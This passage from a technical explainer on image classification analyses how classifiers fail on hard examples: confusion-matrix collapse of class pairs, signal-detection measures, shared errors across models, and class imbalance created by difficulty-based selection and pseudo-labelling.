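The researchers identified these cues by looking at the images. They did not check whether moving the plane from the sea to a runway changed the answer, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Some of the answers counted as confident errors were actually correct, because many of the supposed trucks were mislabelled cars.

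Most of the drop in accuracy on the three shifted sets came from images with high scores. On images with low scores, the networks did almost as well as on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested whether the mix of images could explain the drop by grouping images by score and weighting each group's CIFAR-10 accuracy by its share of the new set. The resulting predictions were most accurate for CIFAR-10.1 and least accurate for CINIC-10, which has the most wrong labels.

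Confident errors that follow a class-specific cue therefore seem to make up the smaller part of the loss on these datasets. But the score can be high even when the errors involve only two classes. If half the networks answer "cat" and half "dog", the score is 0.69, nearly twice the CIFAR-10 average.

### Objections

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch, whereas many developers now start from pretrained models. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces the additional description that complex cues require, because the model already contains much of it. In line with this, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 without pretraining was less affected by the bird itself in Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Pretraining probably weakens reliance on a single simple cue, but it does not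 end repeated errors. In Zhao and Yu's experiment, Qwen2.5-VL kept confusing the same bird species, though spurious cues may not be the cause.

Simple cues are also often the right ones. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) acknowledges this, even though it proposes a method for suppressing them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites extensive work linking simplicity bias to good performance on new data, and treats its role as varying between image tasks. In one of Marty and colleagues' experiments, the bias protected networks from using unreliable watermarks, which were more predictive than the digits in training but harder to learn. The networks relied on the digits at medium dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks only when they had more data.

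The same is true of the two-cue example. If the task were to tell indoor from outdoor photographs, the background would define the class and the animal's shape would be the spurious cue. The easy photographs would be the same, and so would their labels once "dog" was renamed "outdoors", so the training set doesn't indicate which cue the developer cares about.

Finally, some hard images may contain too little information for any cue to help. If the animal's shape were unrecognisable in 20% of the hard photographs, even the shape-only classifier would have to guess on those and would score 90%. Şimşek and colleagues found that very different networks had similar error rates on the images with the highest confusion scores. This could mean that the information is missing or that none of the networks had learned the right cue. Tests with people can help distinguish these explanations, as with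 the rotated objects that people recognised far more reliably than the vision networks did.

Errors also follow a pattern when an image lacks clear features of its class. The networks tended to label such images of birds and dogs "horse" or "deer" if the background was grassy or green.

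## Finding class pairs that collapse in the confusion matrix

If a classifier's errors on hard examples follow a cue, they should be concentrated in a few cells of the confusion matrix, but they can be difficult to see when the matrix also includes easy examples. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs, cars and trucks. It gets 94% of each class right on easy photographs, but on hard ones it recognises only 30% of the cats and labels most of the rest "dog". If one test photograph in ten is hard, cat recall over the whole test set is still 88%, about five points below the other classes, which looks like a minor weakness.

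### One matrix for each level of difficulty

To find pairs that collapse, the developer should build a separate confusion matrix for each level of difficulty. The developer should choose the measure of difficulty and the cut-offs between levels before looking at any errors, since it is easy to move a cut-off until a pattern appears. Dividing each row by its total keeps a class with more hard examples from seeming more confused just because it is larger. The developer then looks for pairs whose confusion grows much faster from level to level than that of other pairs, and tests them again on new examples because some will be flukes.

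Here is an invented matrix for the hard photographs, with 100 of each class:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted car | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30 | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog | 8 | 86 | 3 | 3 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 80 | 14 |
| Truck | 3 | 3 | 14 | 80 |

Accuracy is 276 / 400, or 69%. A quick way to find the pairs of classes that the classifier confuses most is to merge two classes at a time, so that confusing them no longer counts as an error. Merging cat with dog raises accuracy to 87%, merging car with truck raises it to 76%, and any other merger raises it only to 70.5%. Merging can never lower accuracy, so the useful comparison is between mergers.

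Merging two classes counts the errors between them, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can still tell them apart. To check this, the developer can consider only the predictions that fall inside the pair. Of the 94 cats labelled either "cat" or "dog", 30 (32%) were labelled "cat". Of the 94 dogs given either label, 8 (9%) were labelled "cat". The difference, 0.23, is Youden's index, which is 0 when the label carries no information about which animal is in the picture and 1 when it is always right. For cars and trucks the index is 0.70.

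Suppose that for each class the easy matrix has 94 photographs on the diagonal, 4 in the partner class and 1 in each of the others. Both pairs start with a difference of 0.92. On the hard photographs, the difference for cats and dogs falls to 0.23, yet the classifier still labels 94% of the animals as animals, so this is class-pair collapse. Cars and trucks have become harder to separate but have not collapsed.

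### A misplaced threshold or lost discrimination

A small difference can have two causes. The classifier may have lost the information that separates cats from dogs. Or it may still score most cats as more cat-like than most dogs, but label many cats as dogs because the threshold is in the wrong place.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates the two. It pictures the cat-minus-dog scores of the cats and of the dogs as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d-prime, or d′. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the centres:

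d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of cats labelled "cat" and F is the share of dogs labelled "cat", both within the pair. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

For the hard cats and dogs, z(H) is −0.47 and z(F) is −1.37, which gives a d′ of 0.90 and a criterion of 0.92. The threshold is therefore 0.92 from the midpoint, while the centre of the cats' curve is 0.45 from it in the same direction, so the classifier labels even an average cat "dog".

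In the last column below, only the dog row of the matrix changes. The classifier now labels just one dog "cat" and 93 "dog".

| Within the pair | Cat and dog | Car and truck | Cat and dog, changed dog row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| d′ | 0.90 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| Criterion | 0.92 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Accuracy now | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Accuracy with the best threshold | 67% | 85% | 82% |

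Changing the threshold can bring the criterion to zero, but it doesn't change d′. In the original matrix, this would raise cat recall from 30% to 63%, lower dog recall from 86% to 63%, and raise overall accuracy from 69% to about 72%. Accuracy would be 80% if the classifier separated cats from dogs as well as it separates cars from trucks, so the threshold accounts for less than 3 points of the 11-point shortfall. With the changed dog row, the same adjustment would raise accuracy from 71% to about 78%. The cat row is identical in both cases, so low cat recall alone can't show whether the problem is mainly the threshold or poor separation.

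The two diagnoses differ by only seven dogs, which shows a weakness of d′ in small samples. If the classifier labelled no dogs "cat", the formula would give infinity. A common remedy is to add half an example to each cell. A developer who has the scores can avoid this problem and the assumption of bell curves by measuring how often a randomly chosen cat has a higher cat-minus-dog score than a randomly chosen dog. This share doesn't depend on the threshold. If the bell curves were accurate, it would be 74% for the original cats and dogs and 93% for the cars and trucks.

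### Consonants in noise

The method is older than machine learning. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had five women take turns reading nonsense syllables aloud while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. Each syllable was one of 16 consonants followed by "ah". Miller and Nicely published a full confusion matrix of 4,000 responses for each of six noise levels, and further matrices for speech with some frequencies filtered out.

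The consonants m and n are a real example of a pair that collapses. The counts below come from the published matrices, and the last two columns are calculated from them. A lower signal-to-noise ratio makes listening harder.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | m heard as m / as n | n heard as m / as n | Heard as either m or n | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 201 / 6 | 8 / 240 | 99% | 3.7 |
| −6 dB | 177 / 46 | 47 / 163 | 92% | 1.6 |
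| −12 dB | 109 / 60 | 84 / 145 | 84% | 0.7 |
| −18 dB | 25 / 28 | 33 / 32 | 25% | about 0 |

At −12 dB the listeners still recognised 84% of these sounds as m or n, but were not much better than chance at telling the two apart. The criterion at that level was almost exactly zero, so changing the threshold would not have helped. At −18 dB they could hardly separate the pair from the other 14 consonants either. The collapse therefore came between good recognition and general failure, and an experiment with only one easy and one very hard level could have missed it.

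Miller and Nicely attributed the pattern to how speakers produce the sounds. Noise barely affected listeners' ability to hear whether a consonant was nasal, but it severely impaired their ability to hear where in the mouth the speaker formed it, which is what distinguishes m from n. Removing the low frequencies instead scattered the errors almost randomly. Two kinds of degradation can therefore both lower accuracy even if only one makes pairs collapse.

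They also rescored their matrices after merging confusable sounds into groups, then into larger groups, and the merging test above comes from this procedure. Allen, in *Consonant recognition and the articulation index*, pointed out that the apparent clusters in a single table depend on the order in which it lists the sounds, and plotted each cell against the noise level instead. When Lovitt and Allen, in *50 Years Late*, repeated part of the experiment with data from 2005, they found some similarities, but the amount of information transmitted about each feature of the sounds differed significantly, so the exact values in a matrix may not carry over even to a close repetition.

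### Images and cells

The closest equivalent for photographs is *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018). Sixty students classified the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with six students labeling each image. Ho-Phuoc sorted the images into seven levels by how many of the six students were wrong. All six were right on 7,929 images and all six were wrong on 29. He then compared the confusion matrices of people and five networks at the first six levels.

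The images were sorted by people's mistakes, which largely explains why the human matrix is perfectly diagonal at the first level and why most of the networks beat people at the hard levels. The sorting doesn't determine which wrong classes people chose, so those choices are more informative. On the hardest images, people tended to confuse cats with dogs and deer with horses, and the best network seemed to do this less. That network classified 98.6% of the first-level images correctly, so it made some mistakes on images that people found easy.

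The matrices at the top levels rest on very little data, with just 64 images at the sixth level for a matrix of 100 cells. The networks had also trained on all of CIFAR-10's training images, so the experiment shows how confusions change with difficulty, but not how training only on easy images affects them.

A microscopy dataset gives a clearer example of classifiers failing on one class while staying accurate on the rest. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (Lu, Schormann and colleagues, 2019) presents COOS-7, a set of 132,209 images of mouse cells in which a fluorescent protein marks one of seven parts of the cell. COOS-7 has one training set and four test sets. The first test set contains new images from the same plates of cells as the training set, the third contains images from experiments on other days, and the fourth also uses a different microscope. The researchers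 defined difficulty by how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions, without using a classifier.

On the first test set, the network DeepLoc had a recall of 0.989 for early endosomes, small compartments that sort material entering the cell. On the fourth, its recall for that class was 0.684, while recall for every other class stayed above 0.97. The average error over the seven classes rose only from 1.2% to 5.4%. In a dataset with a thousand classes, a similar drop in one class would barely change the average.

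A good part of this apparent collapse may be due to a misplaced threshold. The classifiers mostly mistook these endosomes for the Golgi apparatus, another part of the cell. Since the network recognised more than 97% of the Golgi images, it labelled fewer than 3% of them "early endosome". Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ for the pair is then at least 2.4, higher than for the cars and trucks above. The network could apparently still separate most endosomes from Golgi, but its threshold suited the old microscope.

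On the third test set, the classifiers mostly mistook early endosomes for a different class, the endoplasmic reticulum. A developer who had fixed the earlier pair would have been unprepared for the new microscope. The test sets also did not follow their planned order of difficulty, since DeepLoc's average error was higher on the third (7.4%) than on the fourth.

*Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (Ma, Laydevant and colleagues, 2026) tests image classification in very low light. Its system projects a series of learned patterns of light onto an image and records, for each pattern, only whether a detector registers a photon. On FashionMNIST, accuracy was 63% with 4 patterns, 73% with 10 and 82% with 32, when the detector registered about 17 photons in all. Trousers were easy to recognise throughout. Upper-body garments merged before footwear as the light decreased,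 since the system needed many patterns to separate T-shirts, pullovers, shirts and coats reliably but only moderately confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots with one another.

The errors in this experiment are both random and systematic. In six measurements of the same shirt, the system answered "shirt" five times and "coat" once. Which measurement failed was random, but the system mostly confused similar garments. Because the errors were partly random, adding up five measurements per pattern raised accuracy from 77% to 83% with 16 patterns.

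Each matrix combines 6,000 results from only 200 images, about 20 per class, each measured 30 times. One coat that looks like a pullover can contribute 30 errors. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate system for each number of patterns, so their matrices show which classes need the most information to separate, not how one classifier behaves as its inputs get harder.

### Looking for pairs inside the network

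Several methods can be used to look for confusable class pairs in a network's internal workings as well as its predictions. They could help when labelled hard examples are scarce, or help explain why a pair collapses.

Diao, Yao and Jiang (2022), in *Class Interference of Deep Neural Networks*, started from ordinary matrices. In all four CIFAR-10 networks they tested, cats and dogs had the lowest recall, 87–90% for cats and 90–93% for dogs. The errors ran in both directions to a similar degree, which suggests limited discrimination more than a misplaced threshold. The researchers then computed the average gradient of the loss over all images of one class, and moved the trained network's weights a little in the direction that improves that class alone:

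w_new = w − α · (average gradient for the class),

where α is the size of the step. In one network, a small step that favoured cats cut accuracy on the training set to about 10%. Recall during training showed a similar conflict, with moments when dog recall peaked, cat recall dropped and more cats were labelled "dog".

The loss's reaction is less convincing as a way to detect confused class pairs. With another learning-rate schedule, losses reacted more strongly to steps that favoured cars or trucks than to steps that favoured cats or dogs, although cats and dogs remained the most confused pair. The strength of the reaction evidently depends on more than how similar two classes are.

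DeepInspect, a tool by Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, needs no true labels. It groups images by the class the network predicts and records how often each neuron is active in each group. The distance between classes a and b is

Δ(a, b) = √( Σ_i [P(neuron i active | a) − P(neuron i active | b)]² ),

and a small distance marks a suspected pair. To check the suspicions, the researchers used true labels and counted a pair as confused if its error rate was more than one standard deviation above the mean.

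DeepInspect's headline figure, that 72.6% of the pairs it reported were truly confused, is an average for the closest 1% of pairs. With the default cut-off, the share ranged from 5% on ImageNet to 63% on a small CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-100 it was 26%, and DeepInspect found 72% of the confused pairs. That can still save time, since only about 6% of randomly chosen pairs would have been confused. On ImageNet, a simpler method that compares the weights in the network's last layer did better among the closest 1%, where 32% of its pairs were truly confused, compared with 22% of DeepInspect's.

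Grouping by predicted class could seriously limit the measure's ability to detect one-sided collapse. In the hard matrix above, the "cat" group would contain the 30 cats that the classifier recognised and only a few other animals and vehicles. Those cats are probably the most typical ones, so their neurons may differ considerably from those of the "dog" group. The distance between the groups would then be large even though the classifier had put most cats in the "dog" group. The measure is also symmetric, so it could not show that the classifier mistakes cats for dogs far more often than dogs for cats.

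A recent method, GRAPHIC, keeps the direction of errors. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) attached a linear classifier to the output of each block of layers in a network and built a confusion matrix for each classifier at intervals during training. They then removed the diagonal and treated the matrix as a graph, with an arrow from each true class to each class it was mistaken for. An algorithm grouped classes that the network often confused with one another.

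In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, maple trees and oak trees formed one strongly connected pair. Most maples in the dataset have red or yellow leaves, and most oaks have green ones. The researchers recoloured five photographs of each. The network then correctly classified one maple it had previously labelled an oak, and its output for all five recoloured oaks became less oak-like. Ten photographs is a small sample, but changing the suspected cue is a better test than only looking at the errors, which is what Şimşek and colleagues did with ships and planes.

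In another one-way confusion, early layers misclassified flatfish as men but not the reverse, because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. A symmetric measure would have averaged the two directions and made the connection look weaker.

One version of the linear classifier is trained on the true labels, so its accuracy shows how well a straight boundary could separate the classes at that layer. The other is trained on the network's own predictions and reproduces its mistakes. If the first version separates cats from dogs well near the end of a network that confuses them, retraining the last layer might fix the confusion. If it fails too, the features probably lack the information needed to separate the classes, as they seem to have in Du's experiment with digits and photographs. The comparison would have to use hard examples, since separating easy ones proves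 little.

### Whether different models choose the same wrong label

A collapsed pair is a bigger problem if every available model has it. One way to find out is to count how often two models give the same wrong label when both are wrong. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives the formula as

same-wrong rate = (examples where both give the same wrong label) / (examples that both get wrong).

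The same work also measures how much the two models' errors overlap on individual examples, by dividing the number of examples both get wrong by the number at least one gets wrong. The two figures can differ widely, because two models may misclassify mostly different cats but always label them as dogs.

The same-wrong rate needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. With four classes, two classifiers that choose randomly among the three wrong labels would agree 33% of the time. If two classifiers both have the cat row from the hard matrix and their errors are otherwise unrelated, they agree on about 84% of the cats that both get wrong, because 64 of every 70 wrong answers about cats are "dog". A rate of 84% would therefore be good evidence that both confuse cats with dogs, but no evidence that their errors on individual photographs are related in any more specific way.

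Most of the recent evidence concerns language models. Kim and colleagues tested 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an agreement rate of 87%. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If the models had made independent errors and each been right 70% of the time, the vote would have reached about 95%.

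That work also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group had the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Quite different kinds of systems can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded work against a rubric repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built for such decisions. The cause could be similar training data or an overly literal reading of the rubric, and the results don't show which. Human raters supplied the correct grades and sometimes disagreed, so some of the grades counted as shared errors may be right.

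None of these studies shows a class pair collapsing, because the wrong options in an exam change from question to question. But they do suggest caution about using a second model to label hard examples. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Similarly, if a classifier predicts "dog" for hard cats and the second model also labels them "dog", the cats are counted as correct on the diagonal, and the matrix doesn't show the collapse.

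The evidence for image classifiers is more mixed. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020) compared five methods for recognising 200 species of bird. Combining five copies of one method added about one percentage point to its accuracy. Combining one copy each of two different methods reached 94.4%, while the best single method reached 89.2%. The methods therefore made some different mistakes, though all five failed on the same 192 of 5,661 test images. Part of the gain is puzzling, because combinations of different methods did better with the original labels, about 4% of which were wrong, than with corrected ones.

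### Patterns that only look like collapse

Small cells are the most common source of false alarms. At Ho-Phuoc's sixth level, a class has six images on average. If a network labels four of six cats "dog", the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. In the four-class example, 100 photographs per class are enough to show that the two pairs really differ, because the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.45 to 1.35 for cats and dogs and from 1.6 to 2.5 for cars and trucks.

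Large matrices have the opposite problem, because they have so many cells to search. A matrix with 100 classes has 9,900 cells off the diagonal. Suppose each class has 100 test images and the classifier gets 30% of them wrong, with the errors scattered evenly over the other classes. The average cell then holds 0.3 errors, but about 35 cells will hold three or more by chance. Those cells have at least ten times the average number of errors, so they look like confused pairs even though the classifier has no systematic confusions. On new images, each of them has less than a 1% chance of reaching three again. This is why the fresh test matters, and why the confusion rate to report is the one from the new images. Even a real pair will usually look less extreme the second time, because chance helped to select it.

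In other cases the confusion is real but comes from the labels. If two classes overlap by definition, neither a different threshold nor more training will separate them. Fröhlich and colleagues found that a network trained on Tiny ImageNet often labelled convertibles "sports car", and many of the sports cars in that dataset are convertibles. They also asked 31 people to sort CIFAR-100's photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women. The people made fewer errors than the network but confused much the same classes.

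Wrong labels can look much like collapse, because annotators also often confuse similar classes. The common tern had one of the lowest recalls in Anderson and colleagues' bird dataset, at 49%, and people also struggle to tell it from other terns. If annotators had labeled some Arctic terns "common", a perfect classifier would appear to misclassify common terns as Arctic. The share of mislabeled images grows as the subset gets harder, at least when the measure of difficulty uses the label. It is worth having an expert check the images in a suspicious cell before changing the classifier.

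The measure of difficulty can also create the pattern if the hard subset consists of one model's mistakes. If that model was barely trained, its confusions may be accidents of the training run. After one epoch, a ResNet-50 trained by Fröhlich and colleagues classified a large share of all images as "computer keyboard", "sea" or "possum". Training on the same images in a different order changed which classes it predicted most often. Difficulty scores from a single network this early in training could therefore fill the hard subset with images that the network happened to classify as keyboards.

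A d′ well below zero means that the classifier does worse inside the pair than guessing would, which lost information alone can't explain. One possible cause is that someone selected the examples because this classifier got them wrong. Another is a cue that indicates one class in the easy examples and the other class in the hard ones, as with the background-only classifier that labelled 90 of 100 hard cats "dog" and 30 of 100 hard dogs "cat", for a d′ of about −0.8. One can tell the two causes apart by choosing hard examples with a measure that doesn't use the classifier's answers and checking whether d′ stays negative.

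## Unequal class shares in the easy and hard subsets

A classifier can separate two classes well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. One common reason is that each class makes up a different share of the training set than of the test set. Splitting a dataset by difficulty can create this mismatch even if the full dataset is balanced.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, and 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats are easy, because cats curl up more often. The easy subset then has 800 dogs and 200 cats, and the hard subset has 200 dogs and 800 cats. A classifier trained on the easy subset has few cats to learn from, but most of the examples in its hard test set are cats.

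The class ratio can be much more uneven in one subset than in the other. If 95% of 1,000 dogs and 85% of 1,000 cats are easy, the easy subset has 950 dogs and 850 cats, which is nearly balanced, while the hard subset has 50 dogs and 150 cats. When most examples are easy, leaving out the hard ones barely changes the class shares in training, but the hard subset can still be very unbalanced.

### The effect on the decision boundary

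The earlier example with muzzle lengths can isolate the effect of the class counts. Dogs average +1 and cats −1, both with variance 1, so the log-odds of "dog" are 2x when the classes are equally common. Suppose the developer keeps 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, chosen at random within each class. The term that the selection adds to the log-odds is then the same at every muzzle length:

2x + log(0.8 / 0.2) = 2x + 1.39.

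A logistic model a + bx can represent this exactly. The slope b stays at 2, and the intercept a rises from 0 to 1.39. In general, keeping examples from two classes at different rates adds the log of the ratio of the rates to the intercept. The boundary, at −a/b, moves from 0 to −0.69, so the classifier labels many animals with fairly short muzzles "dog".

| Boundary | Dogs mislabelled | Cats mislabelled | Average error at 4:1 (easy shares) | Average error at 1:4 (hard shares) |
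|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69, best for 4:1 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% | 31.3% |
| 0, best for equal shares | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.69, best for 1:4 | 37.9% | 4.5% | 31.3% | 11.2% |

A classifier trained on a 4:1 class ratio gets 89% of new animals right at the same ratio but only 69% at 1:4. The whole drop in this calculation comes from the change in class ratio, because d′ is 2 throughout and an animal's subset doesn't affect how hard it is to classify.

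Real hard examples are also harder to separate. Suppose the hard dogs average +0.5 and the hard cats −0.5. With the boundary at 0, the classifier would mislabel 30.9% of each class. With the boundary at −0.69, it would mislabel 11.6% of the dogs and 57.7% of the cats, which is 48.5% of a hard subset with four cats for every dog. Poor separation or unequal shares alone would roughly double the original 15.9% error, and both together would triple it.

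The shift may be smaller in practice, because easy examples of different classes tend to be far apart. The boundary moves by the log of the class ratio divided by the distance between the class averages, so if the easy dogs averaged +2 and the easy cats −2, it would move only to −0.35. If the easy classes don't overlap, gradient descent eventually sets the boundary using only the examples nearest to it, and the class counts stop mattering.

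With more than two classes, the same derivation adds the log of each class's retention rate to that class's score. Logit adjustment, a standard method, uses the class frequencies to correct for this kind of shift. In *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026), logit adjustment was the strongest method overall on imbalanced image datasets with correct labels. This suggests that a shift in the intercept is a large part of imbalance's effect on neural networks too, although those experiments did not split the data by difficulty.

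### Classes that are harder at equal counts

The calculation assumed that a larger share of one class is hard, and there is good evidence that classes do differ in this way. *GeoHard* fine-tuned three language models on each of eight text datasets, using equal numbers of examples from each class for training, validation and testing. Three of the datasets are for classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), and five are for classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" had the lowest F1 score in all 24 cases. With RoBERTa-Large, one of the three models, it scored between 3.4 and 22.7 points below the next-worst class.

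The proposed explanation is that neutral examples are unusually varied and lie between the other two classes. Their position alone could have a large effect. Suppose three equally common classes are normally distributed along a line, with averages at −2, 0 and 2 and variance 1. The best boundaries, at −1 and 1, give an error rate of 15.9% for each outer class but 31.7% for the middle one, which can be confused with a neighbour on either side. If "hard" means less than 0.5 from a boundary, the middle class makes up 26% of the easy examples and 49% of the hard ones.

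In this example, the inputs alone determine which examples are hard. As with the selection by muzzle length, a correctly specified model trained on the easy examples therefore still learns the right boundaries, even though the middle class has become scarcer. So unequal class shares don't prove that the boundary has moved. The intercept shifts by the full log ratio only when the chance of keeping an example depends on its class and not on its input. In most real selections, it probably depends on both.

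The researchers also proposed a score for the difficulty of a whole class, which adds the spread of its examples to a term for how close its centre is to the other classes. The score's average correlation with the F1 scores was 0.89, while class-level summaries of three measures of individual examples' difficulty stayed below 0.3. Each correlation rests on only three classes, so these numbers are rough. But they suggest that a measure of individual difficulty can miss a hard class, which would then not be overrepresented in the hard subset.

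For images, Pukowski and Lu compared each class's error rate with its number of hard examples. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.95 for stragglers, 0.94 for confidence and 0.91 for energy. For stragglers, it was 0.96 on KMNIST and 0.99 on FashionMNIST. The confidence and energy figures are better evidence than the straggler figures, which are partly circular because a class with many errors is bound to have many stragglers.

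The correlation can be high even if the class shares changed little. Only about 7% of MNIST images are stragglers. If a digit had twice that rate, about 14%, it would keep 86% of its images in the easy subset instead of 93%, which would lower its log-odds by only 0.08. Unequal class shares in training can therefore explain very little of the 14–19% accuracy that networks trained on easy digits reached on hard ones.

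### Class balance after removing easy or hard examples

Sorscher and colleagues found that the classes in ImageNet became less balanced as they removed more images from either end of the difficulty ranking, because nearly all the images of some classes had low difficulty scores and nearly all the images of others had high ones. They measured balance as the size of the smaller class as a percentage of the larger one, averaged over random pairs of classes. A perfectly balanced dataset scores 100%, and an easy subset with four dogs for every cat would score 25%.

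The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The researchers removed 20% of the images by each of three measures and compared a ResNet-50's accuracy on every class with that of a network trained on the full dataset. Accuracy hardly changed, apart from a very slight drop in the classes where it was already lowest. However, their usual procedure dropped the easy images and guaranteed each class at least half of its proportional number of images. The result is reassuring for developers who want a smaller training set, but it provides little evidence about training only on easy images without such a guarantee.

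Removing hard examples can almost eliminate a class that is already rare. Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on 4,676 sexist and 18,865 non-sexist texts. Removing up to half of the texts at random made little difference. But removing more than the hardest 25%, as ranked by EL2N, eliminated most of the sexist texts, and performance dropped.

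With another measure, the sexist texts disappeared from the opposite end of the ranking. Pointwise V-information, or PVI, is the number of bits by which reading a text helps a model predict its label:

PVI = log₂ P(label | text) − log₂ P(label without the text).

A high PVI is supposed to mean that an example is easy. Removing the easiest 20% of examples by this measure eliminated almost all the sexist texts, while removing the hardest examples did not worsen the class imbalance.

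The formula explains most of this. If the model without the text learns the class frequencies, it gives "sexist" a probability of 0.20 and "non-sexist" 0.80. A non-sexist text can then have a PVI of at most 0.32 bits, even if the model with the text gives the correct label a probability of 1, while a sexist text can reach 2.33. Any sexist text to which the model gives a probability above 0.25 of being sexist therefore counts as easier than every non-sexist text. Sexist texts make up 20% of the data, so removing the easiest 20% removes nearly all of them. In this case the imbalance comes from how the measure treats rare classes, not from how hard the texts are to classify.

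### Confident pseudo-labels

Some training procedures select easy examples without anyone ranking them by difficulty. In pseudo-labelling, a developer trains a classifier on a small labelled set, has it label a larger unlabelled pool, and adds its most confident predictions to the training set.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found that the resulting labels can be very unbalanced even when both sets are balanced. They trained FixMatch, a pseudo-labelling method, with four labelled images from each CIFAR-10 class. It assigned some classes far more often than others, especially early in training, and often labelled ships "plane". They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the balanced ImageNet training set. It assigned one class to more than 3,500 images, about three times as many as the class contains. Most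 of the classes it assigned least often closely resembled other classes.

The problem has not gone away. *CoVar* (2026) still describes pseudo-label selection as often biased towards common classes and easy patterns. Detailed figures come from Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, who used 10,000 photographs of the sky in seven classes. They trained a classifier on 100 labelled photographs, using features from a pretrained ResNet-50, and accepted its predictions on the rest if their softmax probability was at least 0.95. Approximate counts for three of the true classes, averaged over five runs, were:

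| True class | Unlabelled pool | Accepted (easy) | Rejected (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 2,130 | 1,520 | 610 |
| Cirrus | 1,140 | 100 | 1,040 |
| Mixed clouds | 345 | 15 | 330 |

Clear skies outnumbered cirrus clouds by about 15 to 1 among the accepted photographs, but cirrus outnumbered clear skies by 1.7 to 1 among the rejected ones. This is the same reversal as in the cats and dogs example, although this pool was unbalanced to begin with. The classifier accepted 71.5% of the clear-sky photographs but only 4.3% of the mixed-cloud ones.

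Adding pseudo-labels did little to improve accuracy. To separate their effect from that of longer training, the researchers trained a second copy of the model for the same number of steps on the labelled photographs alone. Average accuracy with pseudo-labels was between 0.65 percentage points lower and 0.12 points higher than this copy's, depending on the number of labelled photographs. Almost 95% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct, so wrong labels were not the main problem.

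The imbalance didn't clearly harm the neglected class either. With 4,000 labelled photographs, the F1 score for mixed clouds rose from 0.38 to 0.47 after pseudo-labelling, though some of that gain may come from the longer training. The original labelled photographs stayed in the training set, which probably limited any harm, and the researchers ran only one round of selection.

They also tried the opposite, asking for the true labels of the photographs the classifier was least certain about. Mixed clouds made up 3.5% of the pool but 22% of the first photographs selected, while clear skies fell from 21.5% to 2.5%. Selecting hard examples thus also unbalances the classes, but in the other direction. Here it seems to have helped the rare class, because the F1 score for mixed clouds rose to 0.51 with 4,000 labels, compared with 0.38 for the same number chosen at random.

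### Small-loss selection

The other common procedure is for datasets with many wrong labels. Networks usually learn correctly labelled examples first, so a developer can treat examples with a small loss early in training as correct and discard or relabel the rest. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, explain that hard examples with correct labels also have a large loss. A strict cut-off therefore removes them, while a lenient one lets in wrong labels. Graham-Knight, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal-in-the-Loop for Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data*, describe a similar conflict for rare classes, where imbalance is a reason to give hard examples more attention but label noise is a reason to trust them less.

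Removing hard examples with a single loss cut-off changes the class shares unless those examples are spread evenly over the classes. Losses tend to be lower in easy classes than in hard ones, as *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) points out, so the cut-off favours the easy classes. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (2024) gives an extreme example from CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels wrong. After a short warm-up, most of the images that looked correctly labelled belonged to a single class. Class difficulty was not the only cause, because although CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, the wrong labels had made some labels more common than others.

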